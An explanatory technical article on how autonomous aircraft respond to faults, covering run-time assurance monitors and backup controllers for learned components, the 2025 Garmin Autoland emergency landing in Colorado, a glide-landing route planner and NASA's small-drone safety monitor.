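# How autonomous aircraft respond to faults while still using learned components

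## Faults, learned components and the responses open to an aircraft

An autonomous aircraft flies all or part of its route without a pilot steering it from moment to moment. The term covers small survey and delivery drones, uncrewed cargo aircraft, and crewed aeroplanes whose computers can take over when the pilot is unable to fly. An aircraft with no pilot on board usually has a remote pilot, who is responsible for it from the ground. Engines fail, sensors give wrong readings and radio links drop out, so designers have to decide in advance how the aircraft will respond. Many autonomous aircraft now also carry software that engineers trained on data instead of writing rule by rule. This software may find a runway or hold a course better than hand-written code could, but it can go wrong even when nothing on the aircraft is broken.

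A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part of the aircraft or in its inputs, such as a failed engine, an iced-up airspeed sensor, a lost data link or a wrong position estimate. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as terrain ahead, nearby traffic or people below. A drone with no fault can still face a hazard if it is heading for a tower, and a dead motor over an empty field creates little hazard. The severity of a fault depends on where the aircraft is. A 200 m position error that does little harm over open sea may be fatal in a valley.

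### Broken parts and unfamiliar inputs

A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or trained by trial and error. It is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of numerical weights to turn an input (such as a camera image) into an output (such as an estimate that the runway centreline is 3 m to the left). A typical error occurs when the image is unlike those in the training data. The output is then wrong even though the camera and processor are working and the network's arithmetic is correct. Engineers call such an image an out-of-distribution input.

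A fault can also cause this sort of error. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's own body changes. A weak motor changes the aircraft's body, so a controller that learned to fly with four healthy motors is in effect flying an aircraft it never trained on.

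Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, note that most aircraft carry three or four copies of critical equipment and compare them by voting to find the one that has failed. They doubt that this is the best remedy for AI, which can be brittle and fail in unusual ways. If three identical copies of a network receive the same misleading image, they all return the same wrong answer, so voting can't detect the error. Nuclear engineers have met the same problem in ordinary software. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, operating experience in the nuclear industry suggests that the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use versions with different designs.

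A network's estimate of its own uncertainty is not enough either. *GURU* also reports that these estimates get worse as the data shift away from the training set, which is where an independent check is most needed. It therefore makes sense to detect hardware faults and errors by the learned component separately. Engineers at Barron Associates took this approach in a design for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using one block to detect hardware faults and another to catch errors by the advanced controller.

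### Why ordinary verification fits a trained network badly

Verification means showing by proof, analysis or test that a system meets its stated requirements. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the NASA researcher Goodloe describes how this works for conventional software on civil aircraft. Engineers write down what the system must do and analyse what could go wrong, including which faults the system must survive. They refine this into a specification precise enough to define the right output for a given input, and then into code. At each step they show that the result traces back to a requirement. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision.

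Engineers train a network to find runways in camera images because nobody can refine "find the runway" into a precise rule about pixels. Goodloe makes a similar point about birds. One may have many gigabytes of pictures, but it is unclear what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive, mostly multiplication and addition, and it looks the same whether the network is excellent or useless. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states that nothing in the source code of a learning-enabled component can be traced to design intent.

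A common way to measure a neural network's test coverage is to pick inputs until every neuron has been active at least once, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The remaining option is to test the network on examples held back from training. This supports a statistical argument about similar inputs but does not show how the network will respond to dissimilar ones.

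Some properties of a network have exact definitions. One is local robustness, which holds at an input x₀ if every input x within a small distance δ of it gets the same label, so that N(x) = N(x₀). Automated tools can prove this for small networks, but Goodloe reports that scaling the tools to larger networks remains a problem. A network can also be locally robust and still be wrong, for example by labelling an image of a taxiway, and every image close to it, as a runway.

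The more useful exception is that software can check the behaviour of the aircraft as a whole. It cannot check in flight that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, another of Goodloe's examples, but it can check that an autopilot has stayed inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The traditional approach, which the standards body ASTM (2021) calls design-time assurance, requires complete evidence before the aircraft flies. The alternative, or supplement, is to check the aircraft's behaviour during the flight and intervene if necessary.

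### Seven responses, from a warning to the end of the flight

A contingency action is a response that designers prepare for abnormal conditions. The main ones are these, in rough order of how much they take away from the normal flight:

1. Notify and continue. The system alerts a pilot, a remote pilot or an air traffic controller and changes nothing else. The mission stays intact, but somebody has to notice the message, understand it and act in time.
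2. Correct the inputs. The system discards or repairs a bad reading and the usual controller flies on. Safety now rests on the correction, and a wrong one will mislead a controller that was working well.
3. Limit the commands. A safety filter, a function that changes a command or the information behind it so that the aircraft stays safe, alters a dangerous command by as little as possible. The aircraft loses some performance near its limits, and the designers need a good model of how it moves.
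4. Switch to a backup controller. A simpler controller takes over completely. Whatever the better controller was doing, such as threading a route between buildings, usually stops.
5. Replan. The system computes a new route or destination in flight, for instance to hold, return or divert. This uses fuel or battery, may lead into other traffic or weather, and often gives up the purpose of the flight.
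6. Land at once. The aircraft gives up a prepared landing site in exchange for time, at some risk to itself and to anyone underneath.
7. End the flight. The system deliberately brings the aircraft down and accepts that it may be destroyed. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, give the example of a German Aerospace Center cargo project in which a breach of the geofence triggers termination, so that the aircraft does not fly on over a populated area.

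The order is not strict. Ten seconds under a backup controller may disturb a flight less than a diversion to another airfield. A system can also combine responses, for example by warning the remote pilot and diverting without waiting for a reply.

An aircraft can respond to a fault by warning a human, which has little downside when decisions are slow. Hobbs and Li distinguish a human in the loop, who approves each action, from a human on the loop, who supervises while the system acts. They consider the first suitable where there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory. But a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 100 m if its remote pilot takes five seconds to read an alert and respond. If the fault is a lost data link, the alert may not arrive at all.

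False alarms do more harm when the response is stronger. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, compare a lift door with the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Designers of lift doors accept many false alarms because missing a person in the doorway is much worse than reopening the door for nobody. In the F-16 programme, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

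A car whose computer is failing can stop at the side of the road and stay there, an option most aircraft lack. A fixed-wing aircraft needs forward speed to produce lift, so it cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safe circling pattern as the equivalent for such aircraft, while aircraft that take off vertically can hover. Neither is as good as parking, because circling needs working controls, clear airspace and fuel, and hovering drains the battery. Both give time for a decision, but the aircraft still has to come down.

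### Run-time assurance step by step

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted function in flight and limits or replaces its output when safety requires. The function is called untrusted only because nobody has produced enough evidence that it is safe, and it may well be the best controller on the aircraft. The switching form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s and was not originally developed for neural networks.

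In each cycle the untrusted function takes in the aircraft's position, speed and other measurements and proposes a command. The monitor is the part that decides in flight whether an input, an output or the aircraft's state is still acceptable. If it finds no problem, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise a switch disconnects the untrusted function and connects the backup controller, a simpler, verifiable controller that can bring the aircraft to a safe condition. The switching rule fixes the exact test that triggers this, and a further rule fixes when the untrusted function may have control again. (Some designs blend the two commands gradually instead of switching between them.)

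This arrangement bases the safety argument on the monitor and backup instead of the learned controller. Ancel (2022), writing about NASA's research on small drones, says the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, less complex and less likely to fail. The backup can be much less capable than the function it replaces, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a learned controller might fly a parcel through a city while the backup can only brake and hover, and engineers have to verify the braking and hovering. Hobbs and colleagues add that the safety verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it whenever they retrain or replace that controller.

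*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in systems that plan with learned models, notes that run-time assurance requires a backup and a switching condition, so an alarm alone does not qualify. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, say that the monitored function, here the learned component, must still be assured as well, because the parts may interact in hazardous ways that the monitor's designers did not foresee.

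### The backup must still work when the switch takes effect

A switching rule that intervenes only when the aircraft breaks a limit generally acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that are allowed from the states that are safe. The safe set contains only the states from which the aircraft can still avoid every forbidden condition. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state, because it has not hit anything, but the state is not safe, because no driver or computer can prevent the crash. For a vehicle at distance d from a boundary, closing at speed v and able to brake at a rate a, the allowed states are those with d > 0 and the safe states are those with d ≥ v²/(2a).

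Run-time assurance depends on whether the particular backup on board can avoid the forbidden conditions. Before the flight, engineers can work out the states from which it can do so, but this becomes intractable for complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre during the flight and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a circling pattern. Simulation adapts more easily to changed conditions, but its predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

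The aircraft keeps moving between the monitor's last check and the moment the backup takes control, so the backup must work from the state the aircraft has reached by then. Brat and Pai require engineers to verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor may invoke it. They also require the monitor to detect an impending violation early enough.

Any delay in responding adds to the distance an aircraft needs to stop. For example, a drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards a boundary and can brake at 4 m/s². Its monitor checks every 0.1 s and needs another 0.5 s to detect the problem and switch to braking. In the worst case, the drone passes the trigger point just after a check, so it flies on for 0.6 s and covers 12 m. Braking then takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m. The trigger point must therefore be at least 62 m from the boundary.

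| Condition | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every 0.1 s, full braking | 12 m | 50 m | 62 m |
| Check every 1 s, full braking | 30 m | 50 m | 80 m |
| Check every 0.1 s, half braking | 12 m | 100 m | 112 m |
| Check every 1 s, half braking | 30 m | 100 m | 130 m |

The drone can cross the boundary even when the monitor and the backup do exactly what their designers specified. If the trigger stays at 62 m while the monitor slows to one check per second, the drone can have only 32 m left when it starts to brake, and it then crosses the boundary at 12 m/s. If a fault halves the braking instead, the drone crosses at about 14 m/s and stops 50 m beyond the boundary.

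The calculation also assumes that the drone holds a steady 20 m/s until the backup takes over. If the untrusted controller accelerates at 4 m/s² during those 0.6 s, the necessary distance rises to about 75 m. The designers therefore need a limit on what the untrusted function can do between checks, even if they know nothing about how it works.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) formalised this reasoning at NASA with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their rule requires proof of three things. First, the aircraft starts in an acceptable state. Second, the aircraft stays safe until the monitor's next check, whatever the untrusted controller does, and if that check fails, the aircraft is in a state the backup can handle. Third, starting from any such state, the backup keeps the aircraft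 safe for as long as the backup runs.

They applied the rule to a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. An untrusted controller flies the drone in an inner circle, and a backup turns it back towards the centre if it enters the warning ring around that circle. The ring has to be as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. With a turning radius of 60 m, and the 0.6 s delay and 20 m/s speed of the earlier example, that comes to 132 m. In another case an intruder approaches head-on, and the required separation includes the delay multiplied by twice the maximum speed, so each tenth of a second of delay adds twice as much distance as in the airspace case. The proofs are about simplified models, such as a circular airspace with no height.

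Halved braking also weakens the backup. Brat and Pai recommend that whatever disables the main function should leave the backup working, but both controllers on a small drone use the same motors. Designers could set the trigger at 112 m for every flight, but they would lose 50 m of usable airspace even when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a way to move the trigger in flight. The system estimates the current conditions, calculates the states from which each of several backups could recover, and lets the untrusted controller continue as long as at least one backup could recover. That seems better where it is feasible, but the system must detect the loss of braking and estimate its size. If its calculations still use 4 m/s², the drone will overrun the boundary as before.

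The aircraft needs a separate rule for returning control from the backup to the untrusted function. If control returns as soon as the monitor's test passes, the drone may brake a little, pass the test, speed up again and trigger the backup again. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against this rapid switching, or chattering, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that it can wear out actuators. The usual solution is to keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a human operator's approval. There is a case for stricter conditions with a learned component, because the drone may be back inside its limits while the unfamiliar input that misled the network is still in front of the camera.

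## Garmin Autoland in Colorado, 2025: choosing a runway and telling controllers

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aeroplanes that takes over the controls, selects an airport, announces its plan by radio and lands without a pilot's help. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, first got it certified in May 2020. Its first recorded use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland flew it to an airport near Denver.

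Garmin designed Autoland for flights on which nobody can fly the aircraft. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the inspiration was a Learjet that lost cabin pressure in 1999. Its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. In Colorado, the King Air's two pilots were awake throughout, but the automated radio message reported "pilot incapacitation".

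### The flight

The King Air was climbing through 23,000 ft, with only the pilots on board, when it suddenly lost pressure. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and that Garmin's emergency systems engaged when the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin) passed its safe limit. The hazard from this fault was that the pilots might pass out from lack of oxygen, leaving nobody in control over the mountains.

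Autoland took over after Emergency Descent Mode, a separate Garmin function that starts an automatic descent when cabin pressure is abnormally low. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* gives the target altitude as 15,000 ft and explains that Autoland follows if the pilots do not intervene. Autoland then uses the autopilot and automatic throttle to hold the aircraft steady, or to climb if terrain is close, while it computes a destination and a route.

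The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, which was already the pilots' destination, as Russ Niles reports in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*. Shortly after 2 p.m., a synthetic voice gave the aircraft's registration and announced an emergency landing on runway 30 right in 19 minutes, according to the wording that Pulse Kenya (2025) published. The aircraft also transmitted 7700, the general emergency code, which flight trackers picked up. The tower controller closed the airport to other traffic, and the King Air landed at about 2:20 p.m. Based on these rounded times, the automatic part of the flight lasted roughly 20 minutes.

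The pilots could have switched the system off at any point. Buffalo River said they left it on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could choose only between full Autoland and flying by hand. According to AIN, the company also said that they monitored the system and were "attempting communications". A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. A second voice replied that Autoland would not let them change frequency unless they cancelled it.

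Officials confirmed less than this at the time. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, that an emergency landing system had activated and that the agency was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria. Garmin told FlightGlobal that this was the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency. The account of the pressure failure and the pilots' reasons therefore comes mainly from the operator, which had an interest in defending its crew.

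### How Autoland selects an airport

According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, Autoland considers only airports with a published satellite-based approach. It then weighs weather, wind and runway length, and prefers airports with a control tower. Fuel and terrain also count. Twin & Turbine, a magazine for aircraft owners, reports that the software ranks the options by weighting each factor and finds the best runway in 0.8 s or less. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* puts the time at 0.3 s.

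The FAA lists limitations that matter more for safety than the exact speed. Autoland has no link to the aircraft's traffic collision warning system. It may land in the opposite direction to other aircraft, has no information about people or vehicles on the runway, and will not change its route when a controller asks. After landing, it stops and stays on the runway. The Air Current adds that Garmin did not program it to go around (abandon an approach and climb away for another attempt).

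Autoland can therefore steer around mountains and bad weather by itself, but it depends on other people to avoid a collision with traffic. Its radio message helps by alerting them. If nobody had heard the message, the King Air would have flown the same approach even if other aircraft were in the way.

Garmin does not say in its descriptions of Autoland whether any part of the system is learned. Its announcement of a version for the King Air 350 lists factors the system considers, such as weather, fuel, runway surface and obstacles, but does not explain how engineers produced the software that combines them. The Air Current calls the system deterministic, but this does not rule out a learned component, because a neural network with fixed weights also always gives the same output for the same input.

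Accounts of Autoland's development are better evidence. According to Twin & Turbine, engineers broke a pilot's choice of airport into separate decisions, set priorities among them, and had Garmin's test pilots check the weights and the results. The Air Current reports that Garmin needed an explainable algorithm for choosing the airport. Engineers therefore probably wrote the selection rules by hand, as do other developers who keep learned components out of critical functions. If so, the Colorado flight shows how an automatic response to a fault works in service but provides no evidence about supervising a learned component.

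### What the message should have said

The software inferred "pilot incapacitation" from a cabin pressure reading and a period in which the pilots had not intervened. It did not measure whether they were conscious. Autoland's other triggers don't measure this either. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) describes two of them, a button that a passenger can press and a lack of pilot interaction.

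| Trigger | What the system has detected | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Low cabin pressure, then no intervention | Thin air in the cabin and no pilot override | Whether the pilots have oxygen and are awake |
| Lack of pilot interaction | No response at the controls | Whether the pilot is ill, asleep or distracted |
| Button press | Somebody pressed the button | Who pressed it, and why |

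There is a good argument for assuming that the pilots are incapacitated. If they are unconscious and the message leaves this open, a controller may waste minutes trying to reach them. A false report of incapacitation, which is what happened in Colorado, is much less harmful: the airport closes for a while and an ambulance comes unnecessarily. AvBrief cites a local television report that the fire department was puzzled by the emergency response, since neither man needed treatment.

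But a cautious response doesn't require a false statement. A better message would report the trigger and what the aircraft will do, for example: "Cabin pressure low. No pilot response. Automatic landing, runway 30 right, 19 minutes. Unable to follow instructions." Controllers would clear the airspace as they did in December, because they would know the most important fact, that the aircraft can't follow instructions. They would also learn that the original problem was loss of pressure, which "pilot incapacitation" leaves out. The message would be slightly longer, which is a drawback on a busy frequency, but the system could send the trigger once and then repeat only the runway and time.

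The more serious defect was that the pilots could not easily correct the message. They had to choose between keeping Autoland and using the normal frequency. Garmin expected passengers to be left in the cockpit, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to controllers that keeps their hands away from the flight controls. The Air Current reports that the company thought less about what a conscious pilot would want. A control that announces "pilots conscious, automatic landing continues" would correct the message without interrupting the landing. Phil Straub, Garmin's head of aviation, told the publication that the company was learning from the event.

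### Why conscious pilots change the safety case

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, but the standards for those systems require two or three copies of the autopilot, radar altimeter and navigation equipment, as well as a suitably equipped airport. Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Straub said that this standard would have put Autoland out of reach for most small aircraft, so Garmin argued for a less strict one because the system would fly only when the alternative was probably a crash. American and European regulators generally agreed, but Straub would not say which requirements they relaxed.

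The argument is sound for an unconscious crew but does not carry over to healthy pilots. Suppose that Autoland fails once in 100 landings, that an aircraft with nobody to fly it almost always crashes, and that healthy pilots crash once in 10,000 landings. Using Autoland then cuts the risk of a crash from nearly 100% to 1% if the crew is unconscious, but raises it a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, if the pilots are healthy. The King Air was somewhere in between, because ice, cloud, mountains and an unexplained fault make pilot error more likely than usual.

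The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied instead on the rule that lets a pilot in command depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. The pilots also had little information about the system they were supervising. The supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that the system cannot go around. A pilot who doesn't know this may wait too long to take over from a bad approach.

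### What one activation can show

FlightGlobal reported 1,700 aircraft equipped with Autoland just after the Colorado flight. The number had passed 2,000 by June 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), and Garmin announced in October that it had passed 2,500. Walsh counts more than 15 aircraft models and nearly 250 aircraft that received the system after delivery. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation.

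One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing a single trial. To show with 95% confidence that Autoland succeeds in at least 99% of emergencies, Garmin would need 299 independent activations without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Installing the system in more aircraft does not itself add to that count. Garmin's testing provides better evidence. The company completed its first fully automatic landing in early 2016 and, according to Twin & Turbine, had made 800 flights in one aircraft type by spring 2019.

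The Colorado flight was also an easy test in some respects, because both engines were working, the best airport was the planned destination, and two pilots were ready to take over. It still shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme, in cloud and icing. It also revealed a design problem, since the message and the radio restriction would have caused the same trouble for any conscious crew.

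### Which runways a gliding aircraft can reach

The King Air had engine power, so its height did not limit the choice of airports. An aeroplane that loses its only engine can reach only the runways within gliding distance. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner for this case, including its weights and costs. The planner is a research program tested in simulation and is separate from Autoland, but it shows how software can do this kind of replanning.

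The glide ratio is the distance an aircraft travels forward for each metre of height it loses. At a ratio of 9 to 1, an aircraft 1,000 m above a runway can glide about 9 km in still air. This is an upper limit because it assumes the aircraft already points at the runway and needs no height on arrival.

Suppose the pilot must make a half-circle turn to face the runway. At 45 m/s and 30° of bank, the turn is about 1.1 km long. An aircraft descends more steeply while turning, so it loses roughly 150 m of height. If the planner also keeps 200 m in reserve for the final approach and for errors, 650 m remain, and the range drops to 650 × 9 = 5,850 m. The area in which a usable runway can lie shrinks with the square of the range, to about 42% of the original.

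Wind also changes the range because it carries the aircraft along during the descent. In a 10 m/s headwind, an aircraft flying at 45 m/s covers only 35 m of ground each second, so its glide ratio over the ground falls from 9 to 7.

| Conditions | Height left for gliding | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Still air, no turn or reserve | 1,000 m | 9.0 km |
| Still air, with turn and reserve | 650 m | about 5.9 km |
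| 10 m/s headwind, with turn and reserve | 650 m | about 4.6 km |
| 10 m/s tailwind, with turn and reserve | 650 m | about 7.2 km |

Tekaslan and Atkins place a target point, the approach fix, one nautical mile before each runway and in line with it. They calculate the slope from the aircraft to the fix. In still air, an aircraft with a glide ratio of 9 to 1 can reach the fix only if the slope is at least 1 in 9, or about 6.3°. A steeper slope is better because it leaves spare height for flying around traffic or towns.

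The planner then scores each runway:

U = 0.5 × slope + 0.1 × headwind + 0.05 × runway size + 0.15 × no airline traffic + 0.15 × not military

It scales the first three terms against the best available runway, and the last two are either 0 or 1. Avoiding an airline airport is therefore worth as much as 30% of the maximum slope score. The tests used six airports around Washington, D.C. Of 1,000 flights, the planner sent 314 to the small College Park Airport and 278 to Ronald Reagan Washington National, a busy airline airport in the middle of the map.

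### Searching for the path

Once the system has chosen a runway, it still needs to find a safe path there. The planner represents the aircraft's state as its latitude, longitude, height and course. Starting from the point where the engine fails, it calculates the states the aircraft could reach by gliding straight ahead or turning, and scores each one. It then repeats this from the promising states until a path reaches the approach fix. A precomputed table supplies descent angles that keep the airspeed within limits, and no step may gain height.

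The cost has two parts, f = g + h. The first, g, is the exposure to air traffic built up along the path so far. To estimate it, Tekaslan and Atkins divided the airspace into 9,000 cells and counted how often recorded flights passed through each one. They added helicopter routes and no-fly zones from aeronautical charts, with a penalty that is highest inside a zone and falls to zero 500 ft outside it. They measure g in seconds weighted by the airspace's cost, so 10 seconds at the maximum cost counts the same as 20 seconds at half that cost.

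The second part, h, is an estimate that guides the search towards good paths. It favours an efficient descent, a short remaining distance and the right final heading. It also accounts for traffic in a cone ahead of the aircraft and the number of people living under the path. Because g is usually much larger than h, the population term affects the search only where traffic is negligible.

With this ordering, the search cut exposure to traffic in one simulated emergency from 5.6 s to 0.32 s compared with a simpler method, but raised exposure over populated ground from 27.6 s to 148 s. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the aircraft is to collide with traffic and how likely it is to come down short of the runway. The planner's weights reflect a judgement about these risks that the search cannot verify.

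### How often the search succeeds, and how fast

Tekaslan and Atkins simulated 1,000 engine failures in a Cessna 182, a single-engine four-seat aeroplane. Their baseline was the lowest-risk Dubins path, which joins straight lines and turns of fixed radius. This path is also the fallback if the search finds nothing in time. They ran each case twice, first counting only traffic and then also counting people below.

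| Result | Traffic only | Traffic and people below |
|---|---|---|
| Search found no path within its limit | 18 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Search had lower risk than the baseline, where both found a path | 621 of 975 | 697 of 963 |
| Search finished within 3 s and had lower risk | 62% | 36% |

The percentages in the last row cover only those flights to the first-choice runway for which the two methods differed clearly in risk. In the traffic-only runs, the average exposure was 3.9 s for the search and 8.1 s for the baseline. The baseline failed in seven cases, but in every case at least one of the two methods found a path. Tekaslan and Atkins started each simulated flight within reach of at least one runway, so this result does not mean that every engine failure is survivable.

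When its cost function included only traffic, the search took 2.9 s on average on a laptop. The 3 s limit is based on the time the Cessna needs to settle into a steady glide after its engine stops. At about 47 m/s and a 9 to 1 glide ratio, it travels 140 m and loses about 16 m of height in that time. From 1,000 m, the aircraft would lose little height during a few more seconds of computing compared with the 150 m lost in a half-circle turn, provided it is not gliding away from its best runway. Close to the ground, it does not have that margin, so the quick baseline path is the sensible choice. The search is fast partly because it does not guarantee finding the best path, and a version with that guarantee took minutes.

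This planner doesn't use a trained network and, as far as public accounts show, neither does Autoland when it selects an airport. Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson made a similar choice in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026), which uses a tree search to divert powered drones around new no-fly zones. They consider neural-network planners fast but generally too unreliable and hard to interpret for safety-critical flight. An explicit search lets an engineer inspect why it chose one path over another, although the quality of that choice depends on the accuracy of the map, wind estimate and glide model.

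The traffic map is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from less than nine hours of flights on a single day, so it shows where aircraft usually fly, not where they are during the emergency. The simulations also assume a steady, known wind. Tekaslan and Atkins propose sending the chosen path by data link to controllers and nearby aircraft, so the aircraft can move out of the way. In a less automatic version, a pilot or an operator on the ground would see both the search path and the baseline and choose between them, but the aircraft would lose height while they decided.

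## NASA's small drones: a separate monitor that warns the pilot and picks the response

A multirotor drone can hover while its pilot compares options, which makes it convenient for testing how software and a remote pilot can share decisions. Between August 2021 and October 2023, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia flew an eight-rotor drone with a safety monitor that ran separately from the autopilot. The monitor estimated risks, reported them to the pilot and chose a contingency action. In the first 61 flights it only recorded its choices. In the other 54 it could also change the autopilot's mode, unless the pilot disconnected it with a switch.

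The flights did not test the monitor with a learned controller, because the autopilot ran ArduCopter, an open-source program that engineers wrote by hand. Like other forms of run-time assurance, the design could also supervise a learned controller. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, the 2024 paper on the flights, Ancel, Moore and colleagues say they want to compare machine learning in later work with hand-written decision rules, which may be easier to assure but can make the drone less flexible and efficient.

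### How the monitor chooses a response

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. One program estimates risks from the battery, motors, satellite navigation, radio links and a stored map of obstacles. A separate unit, Safeguard, predicts whether the drone will leave its permitted area. It continuously calculates the path along which the drone would fall if it lost all power, and gives a warning if that path crosses the boundary. Another program collects the recommendations and selects the most urgent. A final check confirms that the autopilot can currently carry it out. For example, the check permits flying to a landing point only if navigation is working properly, but it always permits an immediate landing.

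The 2024 paper gives these triggers and responses:

| Problem | Trigger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 m uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below a set level | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle nearby | Less than 50 ft (15 m) away | Hover | 3 |
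| Possible loss of control | Likelihood combined with harm to people below | Continue, fly to a landing point or land immediately | Depends on the response |

After an intervention, the autopilot may resume its route only if the pilot gives permission through a throttle setting. This release condition prevents chattering.

The obstacle limit is the same at every speed, which is a weakness. The monitor compares the drone's position with the map twice a second, so at 10 m/s the drone can fly 5 m between checks. With the 4 m/s² of braking from the earlier example, it needs another 12.5 m to stop, for a total of 17.5 m. A drone flying straight at a building could therefore hit it even with no other delay. At 5 m/s the total is under 6 m, and the limit leaves plenty of room. The check also cannot detect obstacles that are missing from the map, such as a crane.

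### One event, from the sensors to the autopilot

In flight 115, the drone was following its route when the monitor ordered it to fly to a landing point:

1. The monitor read the drone's position, heading and speed. It also used a wind speed of 8 m/s, which the researchers had entered before take-off, and treated anything above 5 m/s as high wind.
2. The high wind put the likelihood of losing control in the "probable" category, which runs from 0.1 to 0.5.
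3. The monitor projected where the drone would hit the ground if it lost control. The point was inside a crowd. From the density of people, their shelter and the energy of the impact, it estimated the chance of a casualty and rated the severity "minor".
4. A table of likelihood and severity gave the response for "probable" and "minor", which was to fly to an assigned landing point.
5. No other recommendation competed with this one, so the monitor sent the command.
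6. The autopilot stopped following the route and changed to its return mode. The pilot later put the drone back on course.

Telemetry carries the monitor's measurements and alerts to the ground station, where a display can combine them with map information. As with Autoland's message to controllers, the wording matters. In the 2022 version of the table, "minor" covers a 25% to 50% chance that the falling drone kills or seriously injures somebody. A pilot who reads only "minor severity" could reasonably ignore the alert. A more useful message would be "High wind, people below, flying to landing point", followed by how to override it.

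The probabilities are also less precise than they look. Experts on the project filled in the table for loss of control by hand, so a likelihood of 0.1 is better read as a category than as a measured accident rate.

### What worked and what the flights left untested

The drone flew over an empty range, with buildings and crowds that existed only in the monitor's data. To avoid losing the aircraft, the researchers did not damage the motors or the autopilot. Before flying, they replayed altered flight logs through the risk model in 92 test cases. The first run exposed a design error, and all the cases passed after the researchers fixed it.

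Ancel and colleagues describe two of the later flights in detail. In flight 97, the monitor commanded two hovers near buildings, a flight to a landing point and an immediate landing. In flight 115, it intervened six times, once because the battery was actually low. Whenever hazards overlapped, it chose the response with the highest priority, as its designers intended. It produced results at least once a second, and in almost all cases the autopilot carried out its commands almost immediately.

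Battery prediction was less reliable. During a flight in March 2022, when the monitor was only recording, its estimate of remaining battery life fell below 120 s, and it recommended landing from then until the flight ended. The researchers had set the thresholds to trigger alerts, but Ancel and colleagues also report that the estimate was noisy and needed calibration. *Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations* (Young, Ancel and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that unfiltered readings of electric current could make the battery models unstable. Such errors could make a drone land unnecessarily or too late.

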